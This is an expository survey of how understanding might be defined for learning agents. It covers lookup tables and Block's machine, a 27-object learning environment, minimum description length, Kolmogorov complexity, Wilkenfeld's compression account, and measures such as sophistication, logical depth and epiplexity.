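# Defining understanding for learning agents: compression, causal models and latent variables

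## What a definition of understanding has to explain

In philosophy and cognitive science, understanding a subject means seeing how its parts fit together, not just knowing facts about it. The ancient Greek *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", was probably closer to this than to knowledge in the modern sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) traces how epistemology later came to focus on individual pieces of knowledge and returned to understanding only at the end of the twentieth century. Philosophers of science avoided the topic because they tended to equate understanding with a feeling of insight, which a bad explanation can produce as easily as a good one. More recently, researchers have set that feeling aside and asked what has to be true of a learner, whether a person, an animal or a machine, for it to understand something.

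Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, describe two systems that each take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP is a lookup table that stores how far an object was observed to fall in one second, two seconds and so on, with no rule connecting the entries. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian physics as d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. These figures are invented but plausible, because the formula leaves out air resistance and the observed distances include it.

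Chen and colleagues ask two scientists, who agree on every fact about the two systems, which one understands falling better. Dr Benchmark thinks that doing well on the test is at least part of understanding, so LOOK-UP understands falling better. Dr Decode thinks that the test gives only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its formula captures something about the process that produced the data. Running the same test again would not help them, because they disagree about what understanding is and what is merely a sign of it. They need a definition to settle that.

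### Some terms

An *agent* is any system that observes an environment, learns from it and acts or predicts. The *environment* is whatever the agent observes and acts on. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, use the example of a car engine, which can also illustrate the other terms. The reading on the temperature gauge is an *observable*, a quantity the agent can measure or perceive directly. Whether the thermostat has stuck is a *latent variable* for the driver, who never observes it, though it helps explain the reading. A *model* is a stand-in for the environment that the agent can use to work out what to expect. It may be as simple as one rule about the gauge or as detailed as a diagram of the whole cooling system.

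An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, whereas an observation only registers the value it has. Setting X to the value x is written do(X=x). A gauge needle pointing to "cold" is good evidence that the engine is cool, but it is no evidence if somebody has pushed it there, and pushing it does not cool the engine.

### Facts, predictions and skills

In Queloz and Beckmann's example, a novice driver knows that one should pull over when the gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that fluid circulates to keep the engine from overheating, that the radiator cools this fluid, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow. Everything the mechanic knows could also be written down as a list of facts, but the novice lacks the connections between them and so cannot tell which repair would help. Knowledge can come in isolated pieces, but understanding apparently cannot. In the Stanford Encyclopedia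 of Philosophy's example, a person can know that it is raining with no idea why it is raining or when it will stop.

Prediction is harder to separate from understanding because many accounts of understanding include it. Kepler's laws gave the positions of the planets to within a small fraction of a degree, but Kepler could not explain why the planets followed them. Newton's laws explained why, and also covered moons and comets. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Kepler understood planetary motion, but Newton understood it more deeply. They also allow for understanding where prediction is poor. A historian may understand the pressures that led to a war without knowing any law that would have predicted it. LOOK-UP, by contrast, predicts well but arguably has no understanding.

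Skill also differs from understanding. Achilles wins fights reliably in all sorts of conditions, but mostly through strength, speed and trained reflexes. Kepler succeeded in astronomy almost entirely because he grasped the shape of the orbits. Both men have what Queloz and Beckmann call robust competence, an ability to succeed that holds up when circumstances change, but only Kepler's depends mainly on a model. Stuart (2025), however, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, defends a kind of understanding that consists in having certain skills and being responsible for having them.

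### Inside the system, or in what it does

Dr Decode holds a *model-based* view, on which understanding is determined by a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. This view has the advantage of separating the two predictors even where they behave alike. For falls that are in the table, and where friction is negligible, LOOK-UP and EQUATION can return the same answers, but only EQUATION contains the dependence of distance on the square of the time. However, it is hard to say which internal properties count, and hard to find them in a real system because the available methods are often unreliable. A representation can also go unused. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Few people would say that this person understands the law, so a model-based definition must also require that the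 model guides what the agent does.

On the *ability-based* view, which is Dr Benchmark's, understanding is robust performance itself, whatever produces it. The philosopher Robert Brandom says that students of mathematics should practise the moves until they have mastered them, rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on, and that this mastery is the understanding. Philipp Koralus likewise argues that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about, in people and in AI. People who hold this view need not judge machines generously. *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments* (Schaefer, 2011) reports that Brandom denies that the abilities of things without language could explain how people revise their beliefs as a whole.

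An ability-based view need not favour LOOK-UP either. For a fall of 1.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 11.0 metres, but LOOK-UP returns nothing if its table only has entries for whole seconds. If the relevant performance includes new cases, Dr Benchmark can keep the definition and favour EQUATION instead. It is still hard to infer a general ability from observed performance. If EQUATION has always been right about objects in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. More tests narrow down the possibilities, but no finite number fully settles the question, and researchers then tend to look inside the system.

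Queloz and Beckmann object that the ability-based view confuses a fact about behaviour with a fact about how a mind is organised. We usually see only a small part of what someone can do, often in routine conditions, and two people with the same record may differ in ways that will matter later. So we ask for an explanation, or pose a what-if question, to find out whether the person's record comes from a model. This explains well why the concept of understanding is useful, but it does not refute Brandom, who could accept all of it and say that the model is merely a sign of the competence.

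### Block's machine

The standard counterexample to the ability-based view is a lookup table with an entry for every possible input. Block (1981) uses it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* against the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block first repairs the behavioural definition that people had drawn from the test, so that intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that meets this definition by using the lookup table but has no intelligence.

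Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough to type in an hour. A very large team of programmers goes through them and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these strings. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

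The question about 1.5 seconds exposed LOOK-UP, but no question within the hour can expose this machine, because none would be a new case for it. If the machine still lacks intelligence, then no capacity for behaviour over that hour is enough for intelligence, and how the behaviour is produced matters. Block was writing about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, but Chen and colleagues apply the example to understanding with little change.

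Block accepts that his machine could not be built. He calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences, the machine would have to deal with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He argues that the machine need only be logically possible, since the behavioural definition was a claim about the concept of intelligence. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber calculates how much information space-time can hold and transmit, and concludes that a memorising machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds. He summarises the calculation in the blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). The two results are compatible. A definition has to give the right answer even in merely possible cases, so Block's machine counts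 against *defining* understanding as performance. But a long and varied conversation is still strong evidence about any learner that actually exists, because no such learner could pass it by memorisation alone.

Block points out that if we add a requirement that the system avoid an exponential explosion of search, the definition is no longer purely behavioural, because the requirement concerns what goes on inside the system. He also doubts that the requirement would be enough. A computer that calculated the path of every particle in a philosopher's body might reproduce the philosopher's typing without such an explosion, and Block thinks it would still not be doing philosophy. This case is much less clear than the table, because someone could reasonably say that such a complete simulation is one way of thinking.

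### The object world

Some environments, unlike an hour of conversation, are small enough for a lookup table to cover easily. Ried, Eva and colleagues built one to train simple learning agents (*How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, 2019). It contains 27 objects, and the agent sees each of them only as a number from 1 to 27. The objects differ in mass, size and electric charge, which are latent variables with three possible values each (charge, for instance, is positive, negative or neutral). The 27 objects cover every combination of these values. There are six experiments, each testing only one property.

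| Hidden property | Experiments whose outcome it fixes |
|---|---|
| Mass | hanging the object from a spring; hitting it with a fixed momentum |
| Charge | placing it near a test charge; moving it past a compass |
| Size | grasping it; submerging it in a bucket of water |

Each of the six experiments has three possible outcomes, so there are 18 possible predictions. In each round the agent receives a random object and chooses one of the 18, which also means choosing an experiment. It earns a reward if the prediction is correct. For any given object, six of the 18 are correct, one for each experiment, so a random guess succeeds one time in three. The agent is not told that mass, size and charge exist, or that the spring and the blow are related.

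The properties are only mildly hidden, because an object's number already determines the outcome of all six experiments. The agent has the information it needs to answer correctly but lacks the structure that relates one object to another. A table with 27 × 6 = 162 entries would therefore predict perfectly, and so would an agent that had worked out the three properties and which experiments depend on each. The two differ when an object appears under an unfamiliar number and the agent sees only how it moves when hit. An agent with a variable for mass can infer the mass from that movement and predict how far the spring will stretch, while the table has no entry for the object. Ried and colleagues find it natural to say that only the agent with the variables genuinely understands its environment, and they note that this is close to Block's point.

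### Tests for a definition

Given these cases, any definition of understanding has to exclude memorising or, in Chen and colleagues' more cautious version, explain what, if anything, is deficient about a lookup table. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) also rules out predictions that come from luck or from blindly filling in between known points.

A definition must also cover new cases, because that is where understanding is useful. Freeborn reads much of the dispute over whether neural networks memorise or generalise as an indirect dispute about understanding. It is hard to tell from a network's size or design which it will do, because the same kind of network can memorise randomly assigned labels perfectly and still generalise well when the labels are real. But success on new cases cannot be the whole definition, because it would not rule out Block's machine,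 which never meets a new case.

A definition of understanding should also allow for degrees. Newton understood the planets better than Kepler did, and an apprentice partly understands an engine. A yes-or-no definition would miss these differences. It would be even better if the definition gave a number, as long as the number ranked the clear cases correctly.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that views of understanding differ over its form as well as its degree, and in particular over whether it must be human-like. A definition for learners in general should not settle that in advance. Many philosophers treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, and knowledge as involving true belief, but whether current AI systems have beliefs is controversial, so a definition in those terms could not be applied to them until that question was settled. Block's argument about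 his machine excludes at least one way of producing behaviour, but it does not require the human way. He imagines Martians who behave just as people do through quite different mechanisms, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

Finally, the definition has to specify what is understood. Chen and colleagues want every claim to take the form "S understands T", naming both the system and the target, because EQUATION may understand falling in a vacuum but not falling in air. A model-based definition must also specify the *content* of the agent's internal state, which is what the state is about and so what would make it right or wrong. A street map of Manhattan normally helps people understand the layout of the streets, not the colours and typefaces on the paper. Similarly, we need to know what an agent's internal state is about before we can say that the agent has understood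 mass and has not merely sorted numbers into three heaps.

Researchers have formalized three definitions in enough detail to apply these tests. Under the compression definition, an agent understands its environment to the extent that it has a short description of what it observes. Under the causal definition, it understands if it has a causal model from which it can predict what an intervention would change. Under the latent-variable definition, it understands if its internal states represent the hidden variables behind its observations, such as mass in the object world.

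## Understanding as compression

Under the compression definition, understanding data means having a short description of them. A lookup table fits this definition poorly because it is as long as the list of observations it stores, whereas a formula such as d = ½gt² replaces any number of entries with one line. Less obvious cases require a way to count the bits in a description. Coding theory provides one, and it also shows that describing data briefly is the same task as predicting them well.

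### Prediction and code length

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, considers how to send the winners of many races between the same eight horses using only 0s and 1s. Three bits per race are enough to identify the winner, but the horses win with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. The sender can therefore give the favourite the codeword 0, the next three horses 10, 110 and 1110, and the last four six bits each. This reduces the average from 3 bits per race to 2.

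None of these codewords is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends. A code with this property is a *prefix code*. In the example, a horse with probability P has a codeword of −log₂ P bits (1 bit for 1/2, 6 bits for 1/64), and no prefix code has a shorter average length. Short codewords are scarce, because using 0 for one horse rules out every other codeword that begins with 0. By Kraft's inequality, a prefix code with given codeword lengths exists if and only if the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all the lengths l is at most 1. Probabilities also sum to 1, so any set of probabilities yields a code, and the codeword lengths of any prefix code can be read as probabilities. An agent can therefore turn probabilistic predictions into a compression method, or a compression method into predictions.

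To calculate how many bits it takes to encode the sequence 0001000010 using a predictor, we add up −log₂ P over its ten symbols, where P is the probability the predictor gave to each one.

| Predictor | Bits for each 0 | Bits for each 1 | Total for eight 0s and two 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 equally likely | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 with probability 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 7.2 |
| 0 with probability 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.32 | 19.2 |

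Encoding the sequence with the predictor that assigns high probability to 0s takes nearly 3 fewer bits than copying it out. Using the predictor that assigns high probability to 1s takes more bits than copying. Fractional bits are not a problem, because the code length is rounded only once for the whole sequence, by less than a bit.

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. Another has about four times as many 0s as 1s and can be compressed to about 7,200 bits. A third records the tosses of a fair coin. A code chosen before the tosses will almost certainly not shorten it much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible sequences. The chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. A code designed after the tosses could use a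 single 1 to stand for the entire sequence. So a short description shows that an agent has found a regularity only if the agent did not tailor the code to the data.

### The shortest possible description

The code for the horses exploits only unequal frequencies. The digits of π look patternless by that standard, yet a short program computes as many of them as one likes. The most general way to describe a string is therefore to write a program for it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts:

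K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits, and U is the computer that runs it. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, however long x is, because any Python program becomes a Lisp program if we put a Python interpreter written in Lisp in front of it. For short strings, though, this constant can be much larger than the length of the rest of the program.

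No program can compute K. Bédard proves this with a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". But this phrase itself describes the number in 19 syllables. If some program could compute K, we could write another program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first string whose K exceeds one million. This second program needs only some fixed instructions and the number one million, which takes about 41 bits. If the instructions take 10,000 bits, then a program of 10,041 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

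We cannot compute K in general because of the halting problem: some shorter program may still be running, and no general method can tell whether it will ever stop. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) notes that we can still approximate K from above. If we run all programs side by side and record the length of the shortest one that has output x so far, this estimate never rises and eventually reaches K. But we do not know when it has reached K, so we usually cannot confirm that a short description is the shortest.

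Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the data, so even if we could compute it, it would have the same value whether or not anyone had noticed the regularities in them. A definition of understanding needs to use the length of the description that the agent actually has.

### Minimum description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle uses more restricted codes, whose lengths we can compute. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) traces it to a paper that Jorma Rissanen published in 1978. In its simplest, two-part form, the principle says to choose the model M that minimises

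L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model and L(D|M) is the number of bits needed to write down the data D with the model's help. If M assigns probabilities, L(D|M) is −log₂ of the probability that M gives to the data, so it is large when M predicts badly.

One of Grünwald's examples is close to the case of LOOK-UP and EQUATION. A table lists the heights from which an object fell and the times it took to land. We could copy out the table, or we could write down the coefficients of Newton's quadratic formula, the heights, and the small corrections that turn the calculated times into the measured ones. For a long table, the second description is much shorter. The formula need not be exact, because air resistance only makes the corrections longer. This gives Dr Decode a reason to prefer EQUATION despite its lower test score, since each further fall adds a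 whole entry to LOOK-UP but only a small correction to EQUATION.

The two-part sum also guards against overfitting, or mistaking accidents of the data for a pattern. A polynomial of degree n − 1 or less can pass exactly through any n points with different x-values, but it may need n coefficients and typically predicts new points badly. A straight line needs only two coefficients but may miss a real curve. MDL tends to select a model between these extremes, and selects more complex models as the data accumulate.

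L(M) is harder to define, because a model can be short in one code and long in another. Counting parameters is not enough. In psychophysics, Stevens' formula y = axᵇ and Fechner's formula y = a ln(x + b) both relate the physical strength of a stimulus to how strong it seems, and both have two parameters. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many noisy samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each sample. Grünwald reports that Stevens' formula fitted better in 67% of the trials, even though Fechner's had generated the data, because Stevens' is flexible enough to fit more patterns. Later "refined" versions of MDL measure this flexibility directly, which removes the arbitrariness in L(M) for many statistical models, but not all.

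Rissanen held that we have only the data, and that a model is a language for expressing regularities in them, whether or not it matches the process that produced them. He did not regard a short description as a sign of truth. Grünwald likewise calls the preference for simple models a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. MDL is therefore a theory of learning, and using it to define understanding requires a further claim.

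### The object world in bits

The object world is small enough that we can count the bits exactly. If the three outcomes of an experiment are equally likely, encoding one takes log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits.

| Description | What it contains | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 27 × 6 = 162 outcomes | 162 × log₂ 3 ≈ 257 |
| Model: labels | mass, charge and size of 27 objects | 81 × log₂ 3 ≈ 128 |
| Model: rules | six links between a property and an experiment | 6 × (log₂ 3 + log₂ 6) ≈ 25 |
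| Model: total | labels and rules | ≈ 153 |

Each rule names one of the three properties, which takes log₂ 3 bits, and one of the six ways to match its three values with the three outcomes, which takes log₂ 6 bits. The model shortens the description by a little over 100 bits, or 40%. This count leaves out a few small items, such as the number of objects (27) and experiments (six). The two descriptions differ in length, even though no test on these objects could distinguish them.

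The model saves bits only because each property fixes the outcome of two experiments. With only one experiment per property, the table would take 128 bits and the labels alone would take just as many, so the hidden properties would save nothing. Each further experiment would add about 43 bits to the table but only about 4 to the model. The saving also requires at least six objects. With five, the table takes 48 bits and the model 49, but with six the table takes 57 and the model 54. By the MDL rule, an agent should therefore memorise the first five objects and switch to the three properties at the sixth.

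The model's advantage with unfamiliar objects can also be measured in bits. Once the agent has seen how a new object moves when hit, the model assigns probability 1 to the correct result for the spring, so recording that result takes 0 bits, compared with 1.58 bits without the model.

An agent can shorten the 153-bit description further by learning another fact about the environment, that the 27 objects cover every combination of properties exactly once. It can then treat the labels as an ordering of the 27 combinations, which takes log₂ 27!, or about 93 bits, instead of 128.

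### From inductive inference to comprehension

The idea that the best model of some data is the shortest program that prints them goes back to Ray Solomonoff, a former student of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Solomonoff wanted to know how to predict the continuation of a sequence, and published his theory in 1964. Bédard explains it by replacing the proverbial monkey at a typewriter with a monkey at a computer, which types in a random program. The probability that this program outputs x is

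P(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that output x

A program that is one bit shorter counts twice as much, so short programs dominate the sum. In Solomonoff's original version the sum could be infinite, but it is finite if each program marks its own end. K(x) then equals −log₂ P(x), up to a constant, by the coding theorem. This is the same formula as in the horse race, but it now covers every regularity that a program can use.

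Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, applied it to understanding in *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005). He treats a scientific theory as a program and the facts it explains as the program's output. He credits the main insight to Leibniz, who observed in 1686 that some equation passes through any finite set of points, even points scattered at random. If laws can be arbitrarily complicated, then some law fits any set of facts, and finding one means nothing. Similarly, a program can always contain the facts and print them, but such a program explains nothing. A theory succeeds only to the extent that it takes fewer bits than the facts, so Chaitin concludes that "understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" He grants that people understood things before there were computers, but says that they could not measure how well.

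Chaitin's own theorem limits this measurement. To prove that a program of N bits is the shortest for its output, we need a mathematical theory of about N bits, so for long programs we generally cannot prove that there is nothing left to comprehend. In *The Limits of Reason* (2006), Chaitin also says that only the length of a program matters, however much time or memory it needs. A very short program that took a billion years to predict tomorrow's weather would therefore count as excellent comprehension of the weather, although its prediction would arrive too late to use.

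Jürgen Schmidhuber, as quoted by Queloz and Beckmann, holds that "whatever you can predict you can compress", because you don't need to store it separately. But *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) focuses more on improvement in compression than on the level reached. It proposes that a curious agent should receive an internal reward whenever it learns to compress its observations better. The agent then gets no reward for pure noise, where no progress is possible, or for a pattern it has already mastered. In the object world, the agent saves about 34 bits for each of the three properties it works out. Compression progress therefore measures growth in understanding, and complements a measure of how much an agent already understands.

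Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory from prediction to action in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). His ideal agent considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. This is primarily a definition of intelligence, but Queloz and Beckmann count Hutter among those who see compression as the computational side of understanding. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the ideal agent is uncomputable, so it can only serve as a standard for real agents.

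### Unification in the philosophy of science

Some philosophers of science had reached a similar view without measuring compression in bits. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena we must accept as given. For instance, several gas laws were separate brute facts until the kinetic theory of gases showed that they all follow from the motion of molecules. Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 and 1989 that we understand more when we can derive many conclusions by reusing the same few patterns of argument.

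In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Wilkenfeld accepts the central insight of these accounts but thinks they get the details wrong. Because they define understanding in terms of arguments, they have trouble accounting for someone who only knows what caused a particular event. They also ignore whether people can use the unified theory. Paul Humphreys gives the example of the Sheffer stroke, a logical connective written A ↑ B that means "not both A and B". It can define every other connective, so a system of logic with only the stroke is highly unified. But "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer formulas are very hard to read.

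Queloz and Beckmann point out that the two-part sum explains this case well. The stroke shortens the list of basic symbols, which reduces L(M), but it lengthens almost everything we want to express, which increases L(D|M). Counting only the basic principles leaves out the increase in L(D|M). They add that for somebody studying logic itself, discovering that one connective is enough is a real advance in understanding.

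### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld's own definition compares two people. One person understands an object in a given context better than another to the extent that they have a representation, and a process for unpacking it, that can generate more information about the object, where

- the information is of a kind that is useful in the context,
- it includes some information about what is relevant there, and
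- the representation is accurate and has a shorter description length.

The definition is comparative because understanding comes in degrees. Saying outright that someone understands something means that they understand it well enough for the context. Wilkenfeld, who has a doctorate in philosophy, says that he understands first-order logic by most standards, but perhaps not if he were competing for a job with the great logician Alfred Tarski. The "object" can be anything, including a person, a painting or a theory.

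The context also determines what kind of information counts. Someone who can recite the fonts used in a logic textbook has information connected with logic, but not the kind we want from a logic student. The definition refers to a *kind* of information because a person who can answer more questions about logic understands it better, even if nobody needs those answers now. It also has a clause about relevance because someone who generates plenty of the right information but cannot tell which of it matters seems to understand less than someone who can.

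Pairing the representation with a process solves the problem of the program that takes a billion years, because only the information the person can actually generate counts. Wilkenfeld is less committed to the requirement that the representation be accurate. Philosophers disagree about whether the chemists who believed in phlogiston understood combustion, but he keeps the requirement "until there is good reason to take it out". He also takes it as implied that the representation should not generate too much falsehood. Otherwise a contradiction would give the greatest understanding, because every statement follows from it in classical logic.

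Wilkenfeld adopts two-part MDL for the description length. He also says that the ratio between the information a person stores and the information they can produce is what matters, but this is a different measure. In the object world, an agent that has worked out only mass can produce 86 bits of outcomes from a 51-bit description, and an agent that has worked out all three properties can produce 257 bits from 153. The ratio is about 1.7 for both, even though the second agent understands more. Counting the bits saved gives the correct ranking, with about 34 for the first agent and 103 for the second, so it seems the better way to make the definition precise.

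The main case for the definition is a true story. When Wilkenfeld was in graduate school, another student memorised an entire proof that a system of logic is sound, meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood, so that he could work as fast as possible in an exam. If he had forgotten a single step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician does not remember the proof word for word. She remembers that it is an induction on the length of proofs, she knows the rules of the system, and she can fill in the rest. She too would be stuck if she forgot the rules or how induction works, but she can produce far more from what she has stored. According to Wilkenfeld, her understanding consists in this ability to rebuild the proof from a small kernel, and is not merely the cause of it.

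One objection is that some compression adds no understanding. For example, a student could save some space by remembering a quick rule for a run of similar symbols in a proof and memorising the rest. Wilkenfeld replies that the definition concerns persons, and that people would hardly ever find such a rule useful for reconstructing a proof, though a computer might. This is plausible for people, but it makes the definition harder to extend to learners in general. A machine may well find the rule useful, and we would then need another reason to deny that it understands the proof better. The same difficulty arises for a program that makes zip files.

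Another objection is that some understanding seems to involve no compression. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he came home late when he tells her that a meeting ran long. She knows one isolated fact about a cause, which doesn't compress any other information. Wilkenfeld answers that the definition only ranks people by how well they understand something. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can work out what might have made this one run long and how he probably felt, and so understands his lateness better than their daughter does. The definition can still allow that the daughter has some understanding.

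This gets the ranking right, but it does not explain what the daughter's understanding consists of. Another child who knew only that he came home at seven would have a fact of about the same length and could generate about as much from it, but would not understand why he was late. Wilkenfeld could say that the useful information in this context is about causes. But then the two children differ because only the daughter knows the cause, and compression plays no part.

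## Objections to the compression definition and how it has been repaired

A familiar objection is that a program that makes zip files shortens a text without understanding what it is about. Queloz and Beckmann answer by looking at how the program works. It finds recurring strings and frequent symbols, and anyone could use these regularities to guess roughly what comes next. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues have turned an ordinary file compressor into a generator of new data, although its output was noisy. So the program picks up some structure, but only in how strings recur and not in the subject of the text.

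A stenographer could also use shorthand to shorten the records of Tycho Brahe, the astronomer whose observations Kepler used. The shorter version would not help anyone predict where Venus will be next month. Kepler shortened the same records by finding regularities in how the planets move. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression always reflects sensitivity to some structure, and that we have to ask whether that structure belongs to the target or the notation.

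A defender of the compression definition could say that the shorthand is not the shortest description, because it abbreviates the words but not the positions. To shorten those, we have to find the orbits. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever similarly argues that because text reflects the world, a language model that compresses text well enough must recover the facts behind it, much as predicting the end of a detective story requires working out who did it. But this only applies to very good compression. Someone with excellent shorthand and no astronomy may save more bits than someone who has noticed a rough rule about Venus, so counting all the bits saved would wrongly rank the first person higher. We should count only the bits saved on the positions, which means specifying the target first. Freeborn builds this into a definition by requiring stable "bridge principles" that connect the agent's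 internal model to its target.

### Shorter but harder to use

The Sheffer stroke reduces the connectives of logic to one. Jean Nicod went further in 1917 and derived propositional logic from a single axiom written with the stroke:

(A ↑ (B ↑ C)) ↑ ((D ↑ (D ↑ D)) ↑ ((E ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ E) ↑ (A ↑ E))))

Few people can understand this, let alone reason with it. Even "A if and only if B" takes 12 letters and 11 strokes when written as two implications.

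Queloz and Beckmann reply that the stroke reduces the number of symbols but makes every formula longer. This is correct for formulas written only with the stroke. But we could define the other connectives once, adding a small fixed length, and then use them as abbreviations. The total length would be close to that of a standard system, yet Nicod's axiom would be as hard to reason from as before. Description length therefore doesn't fully capture ease of use. Queloz and Beckmann partly allow for this, because they also expect people's models to be easy to manipulate in thought.

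### Skill and practical wisdom

Other critics hold that the deepest understanding resists compression. Aristotle's person of practical wisdom judges particular cases well without applying explicit rules, and a master craftsman often cannot say what guides the work. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a mental model need not consist of statements. A chess grandmaster's sense of a position involves such a model, which we can detect in their play. Queloz and Beckmann also argue that a wise person does not store every past situation in full, and that success in new cases is evidence of compression. They count a sense of what a situation calls for as a kind of prediction, such as predicting which step would calm a conflict.

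Success in new cases shows that the person has more than a list of answers, but it does not show that what they have is short. A judge who remembered a thousand cases in detail and followed the most similar one could decide new cases with almost no compression. It is also unclear what data a moral judgement compresses. We can observe whether a step calms a conflict, but we cannot observe in the same way whether a consideration matters morally.

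### Why total length is the wrong measure

Suppose one string consists of a million 0s and another records a million tosses of a fair coin. The Kolmogorov complexity of the first is tiny, and that of the second is almost certainly about a million bits. If Kolmogorov complexity measured how much there is to understand, the coin tosses would be the richest data possible, although they contain no pattern. Counting the bits saved by compression instead overrates the 0s. A short program saves nearly a million bits on them, far more than any program could save on an equally long stretch of an encyclopaedia, but we can take in the 0s at a glance.

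How much there is to understand seems to depend instead on the length of the model in a two-part description, excluding the part that records accidental details. This model is very short for both the 0s and the coin tosses. It is hard to decide where the model should end and the accidental details should begin.

### Separating structure from noise

Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to do this in a talk in Tallinn in 1974. A model of a string x is a finite set S of strings that includes x, and we describe x by first describing S and then saying which member x is. The second step takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. The *structure function* gives the fewest bits that this step can take if we allow at most α bits for describing the set:

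h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }

Suppose x is a string of 10,000 bits with exactly 2,000 1s in random places. The set of all 10,000-bit strings is easy to describe, but picking x out of it takes 10,000 bits. Using about 14 more bits to specify that the strings have 2,000 1s reduces this to about 7,213. After that, each further bit used to describe the set saves at most about one bit in picking out x, so a larger model only moves random details of x from one part of the description to the other. As *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) notes, the number of bits needed to pick out x never rises as α, the limit on bits for describing the set, increases. It reaches zero when α is about K(x), because the set can then contain x alone.

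The *sophistication* of x is the size of the model at the point where adding to it stops paying off. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a simple version of the definition, as the smallest K(S) for which

K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c

where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given S, and c is a small allowance. The condition means that x is a typical member of S, with no further pattern that would help to pick it out. In the example, the sophistication is at most a few dozen bits plus a constant, although K(x) is over 7,200.

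Sophistication is uncomputable, and by a theorem of Chaitin's, no given formal system can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, which Finzi and colleagues put at no more than a few thousand bits for typical machines. Sophistication also ignores how long a computation takes. Mixing two fluids produces complicated swirls, but with unlimited computing power we might reproduce them from simple laws and a suitable starting state, and their sophistication would then be low.

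The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that does consider time. The *logical depth* of a string is roughly the number of steps its shortest program takes to run. Both the 0s and the coin tosses are shallow, because their shortest programs do little more than print. A string is deep if its shortest program runs for a long time. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* calls the idea "clever and appealing" but says it has several drawbacks. One is that we usually cannot find the shortest program, so we cannot time it. Logical depth also measures computing time rather than structure, and the result of a very long computation may look like noise to everyone.

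### Observers with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues instead fix how much time the observer has. For a source of data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. This is the two-part sum of MDL with a time limit. The length of the program that minimizes this sum is the *epiplexity* of the data. The second term for that program is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, the part this observer cannot predict.

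| Measure | Constant string | Random string | Output of a short but slow program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | low | about the length of the string | low |
| Sophistication | low | low | low |
| Logical depth | low | low | high |
| Epiplexity | low | low | low if the observer has time to run the program; otherwise it depends on what patterns the observer can find |

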